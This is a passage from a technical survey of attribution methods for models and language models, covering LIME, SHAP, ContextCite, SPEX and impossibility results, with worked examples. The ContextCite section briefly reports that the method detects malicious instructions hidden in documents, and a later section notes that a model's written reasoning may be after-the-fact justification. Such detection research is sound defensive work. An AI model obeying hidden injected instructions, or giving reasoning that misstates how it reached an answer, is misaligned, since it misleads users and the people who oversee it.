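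The altered texts are also far from anything a person would write. For each sample, LIME picks a number between one and the number of distinct words, with equal probability, and deletes that many of them at random. On average, it deletes slightly more than half the distinct words. At the default bandwidth, a text missing half its distinct words still gets about half the weight of a nearly complete one.

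Deleting words can even change the values of the words that remain. Mardaoui and Garreau analysed models that represent a text as a vector of word frequencies, with extra weight for rare words, and scale the vector to a length of 1. If a text has four equally weighted words, each gets the value 0.5. After two are deleted, the other two rise to 0.71. The model's output then reflects both the missing words and the higher values of the rest.

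LIME can still work well on simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that it gives large scores to the words that determine the output of small decision trees. For a linear model, a word's score is roughly its coefficient times its value in the text. The proofs assume a large enough sample and leave out the step in which LIME selects a limited number of words.

One alternative to deletion is to replace a word with others that would fit. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this for tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The score of a token is

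log [ P(response | prompt) / average of P(response | prompt with another token in that place) ]

The average covers the language model's entire vocabulary, including the original token, and weights each candidate by the probability the model assigns it in that position. This is the conditional rule from earlier sections. It avoids broken sentences but requires one run per vocabulary entry, or about 50,000 runs for GPT-2. It also requires the model's token probabilities, which are readily available only when the model runs locally.

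A negative score means that the response would have been more likely with other tokens. Given a prompt with the labels "Passage" and "Question", a small Llama model gave a garbled answer about a space probe's launch, and the fragment "age" in "Passage" had a negative score. The response would have been more likely with a fragment that suggested the word "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

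The same experiment shows that the unit of scoring matters for text as it does for images. "Question" was a single token and scored high, but "Passage" was split into two tokens, which scored lower, possibly because each fragment makes the other easy to guess, so replacing only one removes little information.

### When two passages say the same thing

Suppose a language model receives two passages and a question about when a bridge opened. In the first case, both passages give the year 1932. The model answers "1932" with a probability of 0.9 if it has at least one passage and 0.1 if it has neither. In the second case, one passage says the bridge opened in the same year as the opera house, and the other says the opera house opened in 1932. The probability is 0.9 with both passages and 0.1 otherwise.

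| Score | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | +0.8 |

As before, leave-one-out gives redundant features no credit. Someone who trusts these scores and deletes both passages will lose the answer.

Shapley values do credit both passages, but the scores are the same in the two cases, so they don't show whether the passages repeat or complete each other. The interaction in the last row does show this. It is the output with both passages, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. A negative value means the passages overlap, and a positive value means they work together.

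Repetition also dilutes Shapley values. If ten passages all give the year, they split the credit and each scores 0.08, so a passage that contributes 0.1 by itself would rank above all ten. An analyst can score the ten as a group, but only after working out which passages belong together. Testing every pair among 100 passages would take 4,950 deletions, and deleting pairs would still miss a fact that appears three times.

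### ContextCite

For long prompts, the most practical advance has been to assume that only a few parts matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply this idea to the documents that a user supplies with a question. The method works as follows:

1. Generate a response from the full documents and keep its wording fixed.
2. Divide the documents into sources, usually sentences.
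3. Delete a random selection of the sources and compute the probability that the model would give the same response. Repeat this a few dozen times.
4. Convert each probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Fit a linear surrogate to the results with LASSO, so that most sources score zero.

A linear model fitted to probabilities can predict impossible values. In the first bridge example, a fit that weights all four combinations equally predicts a probability of 1.1 for the full prompt. Converting the probabilities to log-odds avoids this problem because log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

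In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 altered prompts to explain an answer about the weather in Antarctica drawn from 98 sentences of source text. Leave-one-out would have needed a run for every sentence. Fewer runs were enough because two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and deleting both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

They then tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles, using the language models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They deleted the highest-scoring sources and measured how far the probability of the response fell. With 32 altered prompts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and a measure of textual similarity. Attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, did nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi.

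ContextCite looks for the sources that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. A sentence that the model misread should therefore still score high. This makes the method useful for finding malicious instructions hidden in a document. In tests with two kinds of attack, the hidden instruction was the highest-scoring source more than 95% of the time.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) criticise ContextCite as sensitive to redundancy, computationally demanding and limited to whole sentences. The objection about redundancy is well founded. Each source is missing from about half of the altered prompts, so if a fact appears in five sentences, all five are missing from only about one prompt in 32. A run with 32 altered prompts may therefore include just one prompt without the fact, or none. The objection about whole sentences is weaker,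 because Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words as sources, and the method can score any stretch of the response.

Pramanik and colleagues' comparison is also hard to interpret. They mixed irrelevant story text with passages that contained the answer, then subtracted the weight on the story text from the weight on the passages. The weights sum to one and HETA's are never negative, so HETA's score can't exceed 1. But they report scores between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA, and between −0.18 and −0.09 for ContextCite.

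Another way to save runs is to score large parts of the input first, as in the hierarchical version of leave-one-out described in *AttriBoT* (2024). Take a document with 100 paragraphs of ten sentences each. Deleting every sentence separately takes 1,000 runs, but deleting each paragraph and then only the sentences of the top five takes 150. As with ordinary leave-one-out, two paragraphs that repeat each other may both score near zero, in which case their sentences are never scored. *AttriBoT* also describes using a smaller language model as a stand-in for the original, but smaller stand-ins gave attributions less faithful to the original model.

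### SPEX and interactions among many features

A linear surrogate has no term for the way two features combine. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SHAP and similar methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although each word is usually negative and only the pair is positive. Existing methods that score interactions work only up to about 20 features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three.

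In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) raised the limit to about 1,000 features. They write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of features. A term adds a fixed amount to the output if an even number of the features in its set are present, and subtracts the same amount if the number is odd. In the bridge example, the term for the pair is −0.2 when either passage is enough and +0.2 when both are needed, while the terms for single passages are the same in both cases.

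The full sum has 2^n terms for n features, but Kang and colleagues argue that in practice only a few are large, and that these involve few features. SPEX finds them without checking every set. It uses an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals, to choose which features to mask. Each important set of features produces a characteristic pattern of sign changes across the masked inputs, and a decoder identifies the set from this pattern.

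The number of masked inputs is about

C × 2^b × t × log(n)

The experiments used C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, where t roughly limits how many features can interact. With a base-2 logarithm, these values give about 38,000 model runs for 1,000 features. This is far fewer than the number of possible interactions, but over a thousand times as many runs as ContextCite used on its 98 sentences. *ProxySPEX* (2025) presents a successor that aims to reduce the number of runs.

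Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of reading questions. For long inputs, it predicted the model's output on masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score features one at a time. On questions that require several sentences from different articles, the interactions it found agreed with the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary. For short inputs, older interaction methods were about as accurate, but they needed rapidly more computation as length increased.

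The accuracy test used random masks, which remove about half of the features. A surrogate can be accurate on these fragments but less accurate near the complete text, which users normally want explained. Kang and colleagues also tested removing the most influential features from the full text, and SPEX again did better than single-feature methods on long inputs.

### Estimating every single deletion at once

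In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, showed that the number of model calls needed for leave-one-out doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt. For an error proportional to ε, their algorithm needs at most a constant times

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

calls to estimate the effects of all single deletions, with a 99% chance that every estimate is accurate enough. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

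The algorithm makes deletion gradual by giving each part of the prompt a weight w, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted), which controls how much the model can attend to it. The effect of changing a part's weight is then a sum of terms in w, w², w³ and so on. The model's gradient gives the first term exactly for every part at once. To estimate the later terms, the algorithm computes how the gradient changes when all the weights change in random proportions. These measurements are called sketches. Finally, the algorithm deletes the few parts with the most uncertain estimates and measures their effects directly.

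The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- **Stability**: the later terms must shrink quickly, and their total size must not grow with the length of the prompt.
- **Access to gradients**: the user needs the model's internals, so the algorithm doesn't work through an ordinary interface that returns only text.
- **A fixed response**: the algorithm estimates how the probability of one given response changes, not what the model would write instead.

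The number of calls doesn't depend on the prompt's length, but it can still be large. With the constants in the proof, an ε of 1/64 and a 99% chance of success require about 74,000 calls, so the guarantee doesn't reduce the number of calls for prompts with fewer parts than that. Proofs of this kind often use larger constants than necessary, and the experiment used only eight sketches per trial.

In that experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short news items and a question that only the seventh could answer. They deleted the seventh item to measure its effect and applied the sketches to the other eleven. The later terms shrank as the theory requires, at least up to the fourth, and the estimates varied less than those of an older sketching method. But the stability test never removed the seventh item, so it doesn't show whether the condition holds for the item that mattered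 most. The researchers call the experiments extremely minimal and note that twelve ordinary deletions may be faster.

Faster leave-one-out also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If two passages both give the year 1932, deleting either one leaves the year in the other, so even a perfect estimate of each deletion's effect is zero.

### Tests with repeated and reworded prompts

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, directly tested how attributions respond to redundancy. They duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of prompts, and compared the attributions only when the model's output stayed the same. They also proposed a score called RISE, unrelated to the older RISE for images. It measures how much information a part of the prompt gives about the output beyond what all the other parts provide, divided by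 the total for all parts.

By this definition, two identical passages both score zero, as they do in leave-one-out. Sengupta and colleagues prove this, but they also state that adding a redundant passage doesn't change the scores of the original passages. These claims contradict each other, because if the only passage with the answer has a positive score, adding an exact copy reduces that score to zero.

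The results are less favourable to RISE than their summary suggests. The evaluation used questions about Wikipedia passages and measured how similar the ranking stayed, how many of the top five parts stayed the same, and how much credit was split between duplicates.

| Method | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap | Split between duplicates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
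| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Perturbation had the most stable ranking and attention split the least credit. RISE split less credit than perturbation, but its ranking was less stable. Sengupta and colleagues argue that RISE's low rank correlation is intentional, because the method moves credit away from repeated text. They may be right, but an arbitrary shift in credit could also lower the correlation. In a second test, on 30 examples with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out had identical averages on both measures.

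Deletion caused a practical problem in the tests. In one prompt, perturbation gave 92% of the credit to the question and almost none to the passages, because the model can't produce the right answer without the question. This is correct but doesn't help someone who wants to know which passage the answer came from. ContextCite avoids this problem by keeping the question and deleting only from the documents.

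### Long answers, random generation and reasoning

A classifier returns a single number to explain, but a language model may return several pages. Pramanik and colleagues point out that generated text needs a separate attribution for every output token. With 98 sources and a 500-token answer, that makes 49,000 scores. Computing them is manageable, because one run on an altered prompt can give the probability of every token in a fixed answer. But that is too many scores for a person to read, so ContextCite scores one statement at a time.

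Even then, the two-passage problem can hide a source when one of the passages is in the answer itself. ContextCite computes the probability of a statement given everything the model has written before it. If the first sentence of the answer copies a date from a document and the fifth repeats it, deleting the document may barely change the fifth sentence's probability, because the date is still available in the first.

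Measuring the probability of a fixed wording also causes problems. If a passage is removed from the input, the model might write "It opened in 1932" rather than "The bridge was completed in 1932". The probability of the original sentence then falls sharply, although the content is the same.

Most language models also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Shilpika and colleagues therefore generated 500 responses to each prompt and explained the most frequent one. This works for the short continuations they studied, but 500 answers of several paragraphs each may well all differ, with none representing what the model usually says.

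Reasoning models write text between the prompt and the answer. If an analyst keeps this reasoning fixed while deleting parts of the prompt, the model can often get the answer from the reasoning, which makes the prompt seem unimportant. If the model reasons again after each deletion, every run takes much longer and the reasoning may differ by chance. When a model uses tools, the analyst must also choose between keeping the tool results fixed and running the tools again. Deleting one sentence from a request might lead the model to search for something else and receive different documents, which a test on the original documents would miss.

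Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for scoring its input. Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, notes that the written steps may be justifications produced after the fact, and that scores for parts of the input don't show how the reasoning fits together. To test whether the steps were complete, Yang had a second system carry them out without seeing the original problem. It recovered 98% of the first model's correct answers on school mathematics problems, but only 39% on questions that combine facts from several articles, because those steps left out the facts they relied on.

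## What a score does not say about how the model would respond

People who read a feature's score often want to know how the output would change if the feature changed. Even an exact Shapley value may not provide this information, and a model with only one feature shows why.

For the model f(x) = x², with data spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is 1/3. The model has only one feature, so that feature's Shapley value is the output minus this average.

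| x | Output | Shapley value | Change in output if x rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.81 | +0.48 | −0.17 |
| −0.3 | 0.09 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | +0.01 |
| 0.577 | 0.33 | 0 | +0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | +0.48 | +0.19 |

At x = −0.9 the score is positive, but raising x lowers the output. At x = 0.577 the score is zero, although the output is sensitive to x. The score is the same at −0.9 and 0.9, but raising x changes the output in opposite directions, so no rule that predicts the direction from the score alone can be right for both. Over the whole range, the sign of the score predicts the sign of the slope no better than chance, matching it for exactly half of the inputs.

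*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky et al., 2025) distinguishes two meanings of a positive score. In gradients and other methods that describe the model near the input, a positive score means that raising the feature raises the output. In SHAP and other methods that compare the input with a baseline, it means that the output is higher because the feature differs from its baseline value. These meanings can conflict even in a linear model. In an earlier example, a house's size scored −€40,000 because the background houses were larger, but building an extension would still raise the valuation.

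A common test of attributions replaces features with baseline values in the order of their scores and measures how fast the output falls. Iselborn and colleagues found that on linear models, where the gradient correctly describes the response, the gradient did only slightly better on this test than random scores. The test favours methods that compare with a baseline, so it is poorly suited to choosing a method for predicting the effect of a small change.

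A change in the data can reverse the sign of a Shapley value while the model's response stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) uses the model x1 − x2² and the input (16, 4). If x2 is spread evenly from 2 to 5 in the data, its score is −3. If it is spread evenly from 2 to 8, its score is +12. The slope for x2 is −8 in both cases, so a small increase in x2 lowers the output.

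### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every method with two properties:

- **Completeness**: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline data.
- **Linearity**: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

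Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients. LIME and leave-one-out are generally not complete.

The theorem concerns the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether raising a feature raises the output. It assumes that some of the baseline data lie farther away, and that the class of possible models includes piecewise-linear functions that behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

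Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides whether the model has the behaviour in question. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of ruling it out when the model lacks it. Each is measured on the model in the class for which the user does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the worst case, the scores don't help, because someone who ignores them and answers "yes" at random 70% of the time already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%.

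The proof constructs models that have the same scores but behave differently near the input. A simple version uses one feature, data spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the input x = 0:

1. Take three models: f(x) = x, f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0. Near the input, the output rises with x in the first, falls in the second and stays flat in the third. All three return 0 at the input and average 0, so all three scores are 0.
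2. Subtract the same function from each model. It is 0 between −0.2 and 0.2 and rises in a straight line to 1 at each end of the range. Its average is 0.4.
3. Each model now averages −0.4, so completeness makes all three scores +0.4. Near the input, none of the models has changed.
4. Suppose the user answers "the output rises" with probability p on seeing a score of +0.4. This is right with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one. Sensitivity is therefore at most p, and specificity at most 1 − p.

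Subtracting a larger or smaller function can give all three models any other score. Linearity extends the argument to more features, because functions of single features keep their own scores when added together.

Fokkema and colleagues' theorem about recourse rules out methods that are both useful for advice and stable. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to complete and linear methods, whether or not they are stable. Methods outside that theorem can also fail. For the function x², leave-one-out with a baseline of zero gives a score of 0.81 at both −0.9 and 0.9. The gradient has opposite signs at these two inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can succeed at tasks where SHAP fails.

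### Tests on trained networks

The models in the proof are artificial, and attributions might be more reliable on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested attributions on networks trained on tabular data and on images. One task, recourse, was to determine whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The other, spurious feature detection, was to determine whether the output was sensitive to a feature that should not matter.

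SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing, so the problem the theorem describes does occur in practice. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the input did better, but only on some of the tabular datasets, so the experiments don't support replacing SHAP with a gradient everywhere.

### Credit for a feature that plays no part

SHAP explains one prediction at a time, but its scores also depend on what the model does far from the input. Amoukou and Brunel show this with a model that switches between two formulas. In a simplified version, the output is X1 when a switch G is 0 and X3 when G is 1. G is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and X1 and X3 are independent and each have a mean of zero.

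Consider an input with X1 = 1, X3 = 1 and G = 0. The model returns X1, and changing X3 has no effect. Yet the Shapley values are 0.75 for X1, 0.25 for X3 and 0 for G.

X3 gets credit because it is added before G in three of the six possible orders. While G is unknown, there is a 50% chance that the model will use X3, so learning that X3 is 1 raises the average output by 0.5. Once G is known to be 0, X3 adds nothing, so its average contribution over the six orders is 0.25. X1 adds 0.5 before G and 1 after it, which averages to 0.75.

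If X3 changes from 1 to −1, the output is still 1, because the model ignores X3. But two of the three scores change. The score of X3 falls from 0.25 to −0.25, and the score of G rises from 0 to 0.5.

This credit is defensible as a comparison with the whole population, because X3 affects the output for half of it. It is misleading for a person whose G will remain 0, because changing X3 would not change their output. The problem is smaller when G = 1 is rarer. In this example, X3's score is half the probability that G is 1, so if only 2% of the data had G = 1, the score would be 0.01.

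Amoukou and Brunel proved a general version for independent features and models that divide the inputs into boxes, with a separate linear formula in each. The Shapley value sums terms from all the boxes, so formulas that do not apply to the input can still affect its scores. A feature can get credit even if it has no effect within the input's box and doesn't help define the boxes. They call such a feature "globally irrelevant", but the model may still use it in another box. A feature that the model never uses scores zero. They also extend their conclusion to ReLU networks. The regions where such a network is linear usually have slanted edges, so the exact formula doesn't carry over, but other regions can still affect the scores in the same way.

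One simulation tested SHAP and LIME on a model that returns X1 + X2 or X3 + X4 depending on the sign of X6, with every feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. The test left X6 out of the comparison and checked whether the two features in use had the two largest scores among the other five. SHAP found 41% of the features in use and LIME found 53%, while picking two of the five at random would find 40%.

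The figure for SHAP is surprisingly low. In this model, the exact Shapley value is 0.75 times the feature's value for a feature in use and 0.25 times for one in the inactive formula. Ranking features by the size of these scores should identify about 80% of the features in use. Estimation errors or some detail of the evaluation may explain the gap. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how often exact Shapley values rank the wrong features highest, though the calculation confirms that they sometimes do.

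### When contributions cancel out

A feature that matters can also score zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features, where all four combinations are equally likely:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), changing x1 raises the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing x2 has no effect. But x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 0.25, so a user who looked only for large scores would pick the wrong feature. x1 scores 0 because its two contributions cancel. Adding it first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it after x2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1.

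Létoffé and colleagues argue that the problem comes from using average outputs to define v(S). They prefer definitions based on whether fixing the features in S guarantees the same prediction. Here, fixing x1 guarantees an output of 1 and fixing x2 does not, so x1 gets the credit. The guarantee must hold for every possible value of the other features, so proving it requires a logical description of the model. Someone who can only query the model can check it on a sample of inputs.

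### Comparing the input with its neighbours

Shapley values can also hide how close an input is to a threshold. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that returns 2·x2² when x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. With x2 = 2, the output drops from 8 to −4 when x1 falls to 0. If both features follow a standard normal distribution, the Shapley value of x1 is 3.75 for every positive x1. So x1 gets the same score at 0.01, where a tiny decrease would reverse the sign of the output, as it does at 3, where it would take a large decrease.

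Their remedy, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives more weight to background rows close to the input, so the score of x1 shrinks as the input moves away from the threshold. When the output at an input is above the overall average but lower than at all neighbouring inputs, ordinary SHAP gives a positive score and Neighbourhood SHAP gives a negative one.

Neighbourhood SHAP does not show which way the output would move. For f(x) = x² and a bandwidth of 0.1, the score is about −0.005 both at −0.5, where the function is falling, and at 0.5, where it is rising, because at each point the output is slightly below the average of its neighbours. For a straight line of any slope, the score is zero wherever the neighbours are spread evenly around the input. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues note that small bandwidths make the scores more variable where data are sparse, and that the scores approach zero as the bandwidth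 does. They suggest plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths, which requires no extra model runs because only the weights change.

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) uses the variance of the output instead of its average. It adds random noise to the input and scores a feature by how much this variance falls when the feature keeps its true value. For x² and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reduction is 0.0135 at x = 0.577, where the ordinary Shapley value is zero, and only 0.0002 at x = 0, where a small change has almost no effect. The score is therefore a better measure of sensitivity, but it is 0.0326 at both x = −0.9 and x = 0.9, so it does not show whether increasing x would raise or lower the output.

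VARSHAP's scores sum to the negative of the variance around the input, not to the prediction minus the average output, so the method lacks completeness in the sense of the impossibility theorem. Amoukou and Brunel instead compute importance separately for each region in which the model behaves similarly.

### What changes if the model is simple

The impossibility theorem describes the worst case in a rich class of models, and a user who knows more about the model can learn more from the scores. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's score by the difference between the feature's value and the background average gives the exact coefficient. For the house that was 20 square metres below average and had a score of −€40,000, this gives €2,000 per square metre.

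Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how far this extends in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with a class of models the user considers possible and keep those that match the prediction being explained. They call the explanation informative if it further restricts the predictions the remaining models can make on some finite sample of other inputs.

By this definition, SHAP with the marginal rule is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees whose depth has a known limit. The Shapley values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained one. A sufficiently deep tree can put any finite set of other inputs into tiny leaves that contain none of these inputs, and then predict anything for them without changing the scores. A tree of depth K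 has at most 2^K leaves, so it can make only a limited number of such adjustments.

Gradients are similarly uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because a tiny ripple in the function around the input can change the slope there without affecting predictions elsewhere. They become informative if the user knows limits on how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change.

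These results give some support to using SHAP on simple models, but "informative" is a low standard. An explanation meets it by ruling out a few combinations of predictions, even if it doesn't answer the user's question. The limit on depth may also have little practical use. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, and the argument holds only if the sample is larger than that. Günther and colleagues also found that explaining several inputs doesn't remove the problem for complex models, as long as the number of explanations is finite.

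### Asking the model directly

A user who can state the question precisely may not need a score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly to find the answer. For example, to learn whether raising x from −0.9 to −0.8 increases x², a user can compute both outputs and see that x² falls from 0.81 to 0.64. Answering a question about one specific change takes two runs, however many features the model has.

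Finding out how the model behaves throughout a neighbourhood in which all features can vary takes many more runs, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features, testing every combination of just two values per feature takes 2^10 = 1,024 runs. That is fewer than the 60,000 per explanation that KernelSHAP needed in Patel's census experiment with 12 features, but the same approach would be infeasible for an image with hundreds of patches. The answers are also only as meaningful as the altered inputs. If an altered input describes a pregnant man, the model will still return an output, and querying the model directly does not make that output more reliable.

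Direct answers are most useful to people who plan to act on them, because even a correct slope can mislead someone who makes a large change. Vo and colleagues give the example of an insurer that computes a customer's risk as x² and explains the model with a straight line that has the right slope at the customer's value, x = 5. According to the line, lowering x to 2 would reduce the risk by 30. The change costs the customer 27, in the same units, so it looks worthwhile. But the risk falls only from 25 to 4, a reduction of 21, and the customer ends up 6 worse off.

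Vo and colleagues proved that, to rule out such losses for every possible cost of changing, the simplified model must never overstate the benefit of a change that actually lowers the risk. They note that LIME and SHAP don't ensure this. They propose that the insurer instead recommend a specific change and state what the model would output afterwards. The customer can then decline if the benefit isn't worth the cost. Nobody loses by this, as long as customers either follow the recommendation or change nothing.

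The recommendation covers only the change it describes. Günther and colleagues show that, for continuous models with no known limit on how fast their output changes, an example of an input with a different outcome gives no information about other inputs. A customer who learns that lowering x from 5 to 2 reduces the risk to 4 would have to ask the insurer again before deciding to lower x only to 3.

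## Combining scores into an account of the whole model

One way to learn how a whole model behaves is to explain many predictions and combine the scores. The model f = x1·s shows why this is difficult. Here x1 is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of x1. As x1 increases, the output rises when s is +1 and falls when s is −1.

If only one of the two features is known, the average output is zero. Each feature therefore contributes nothing when added first and the full output when added second, so its Shapley value is half the output. At x1 = 0.8, both features score +0.4 if s is +1 and −0.4 if s is −1. There are three obvious ways to summarise x1:

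- Its average score is zero, because the positive and negative cases cancel.
- The average size of its score, ignoring the sign, is 0.25. This is large for a model whose average output size is 0.5, but it gives no direction.
- The average output at each value of x1 is zero, so a curve of these averages is flat.

If the features are independent, every feature's Shapley values average to zero over the background data in any model, not just this one. In a linear model, for example, the scores for values above the feature's average cancel out the scores for values below it, however large the coefficient is.

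### Choosing representative explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues avoided averaging by showing the user a few well-chosen explanations. Their method, submodular pick, works as follows:

1. Explain every case in a dataset with LIME, and store the size of each score without its sign.
2. Give each feature a global importance, which is the square root of the sum of its stored scores.
3. Define the coverage of a selection as the total importance of all features that appear in at least one selected explanation.
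4. Select the explanation that adds the most coverage, and repeat until the user has as many as they are willing to read.

This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

To test submodular pick, Ribeiro and colleagues used two versions of their newsgroup classifier, one trained on the original posts and one trained on posts with many misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on held-back posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about Christianity and atheism (57.3% against 69.0%). Groups of 100 people without expertise in machine learning compared explanations of up to six posts and chose the classifier they thought would work better in practice. They did this well even with randomly selected posts, and better with posts selected by submodular pick.

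However, the fault in this test was common. The word "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, so six random posts have a 77% chance of including it. For a word that appears in one post in a thousand, the chance is 0.6%. Submodular pick searches all the explained cases, but it gives rare features little importance, so it may never show them.

It also ignores direction because it drops the signs. For f = x1·s, one explanation covers both features, so a second explanation in which x1 has the opposite sign adds no coverage. The user may therefore see only cases in which x1 raises the output.

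### Averaging the sizes of SHAP values

A more common approach is to average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and rank the features by these averages. This reduces the explanations of individual rows to one score per feature, which doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the predictions.

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a feature can rank first on this measure and have no overall direction. Its example is a model that adds x2 to a large multiple of x1², with x1 distributed symmetrically around zero. A straight line fitted to the model's outputs has a slope of zero for x1, although x1 has the higher average SHAP value. The paper proposes a table that lists each feature's average SHAP value, its slope, a confidence interval and the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear fit explains. For f = x1·s, the table would show an average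 of 0.25 for both features, slopes of zero and an explained share of 0%. This would warn the user that the features' effects are not linear, but would not show what the effects are.

An average of zero doesn't even mean that the model ignores the feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed models that clearly depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every real input. A simpler example has four equally common inputs:

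| Input (x1, x2) | Occurs in the data | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | Yes | −1 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | Yes | 0 |
| (0, 0) | No | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | No | −3 |
| (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | No | 3 |

The output always equals x1 on the data, but x1's Shapley value under the marginal rule is zero for all four real inputs. At (1, 0), adding x1 first lowers the average output from 0 to −1, because the model outputs −3 for half the replacement values of x2. Adding x1 after x2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the two contributions cancel and x2 gets the whole score of 1. An analyst who discarded x1 and kept x2 could no longer tell (1, 0) from (−1, 0).

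Shuffling every column separately before computing the SHAP values fixes this, because the average then includes combinations that don't occur in the data. In the example, it raises the average for x1 from 0 to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that after this step, a small average means the feature can be dropped with little effect on the predictions. The result holds for KernelSHAP even if its estimates of the Shapley values are poor. A large average doesn't mean the feature must be kept, because it may come entirely from combinations that never occur.

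Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) proved in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* that a global score cannot be an average of local ones if the measure scores a feature by its largest contribution to any set of other features. Suppose that in half the cases a feature contributes 1 on its own and 0 when added after another feature, and in the other half the reverse. Its local score is 1 in every case, so its local scores average 1. But its average contribution is 0.5 in either position, so its global score is 0.5. They thought a global score should be an average of local ones, since it would be confusing if a loan model relied heavily on age overall but not for any individual applicant.

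Shapley values don't have this problem because they are themselves averages of contributions, so averaging over cases first or over orders first gives the same result. Taking absolute values breaks this property.

### Scoring errors instead of outputs

Permutation importance and a method called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) measure how features affect the model's errors. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE. It uses the Shapley formula with a different v:

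v(S) = average loss when the model gives everyone its average prediction − average loss when it knows the features in S

A SAGE value is therefore an average of local scores, but these scores explain the loss in each case, whereas ordinary SHAP scores explain the prediction. Calculating SAGE values requires the true outcomes as well as the model's outputs.

Suppose f = x1·s predicts the outcome perfectly. The average squared error is 0.33 when the model has access to neither feature or only one, and 0 when it has both, so each feature gets a SAGE value of 0.17. Shuffling either feature raises the error from 0 to 0.67, so each has a permutation importance of 0.67. Both methods correctly give the features equal importance, but neither shows that the effect of x1 reverses when s changes sign.

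Covert and colleagues tested whether the total score of a set of features predicts how well a new model can do with only those features. For each of five datasets, they trained models on several thousand sets of features and calculated the correlation between the total score and the model's performance:

| Dataset | SAGE | Permutation importance | Drop one feature and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.978 |
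| Bike rentals | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.965 |
| Credit quality | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.262 |
| Breast cancer genes | 0.861 | 0.858 | −0.037 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.487 | 0.486 | −0.454 |

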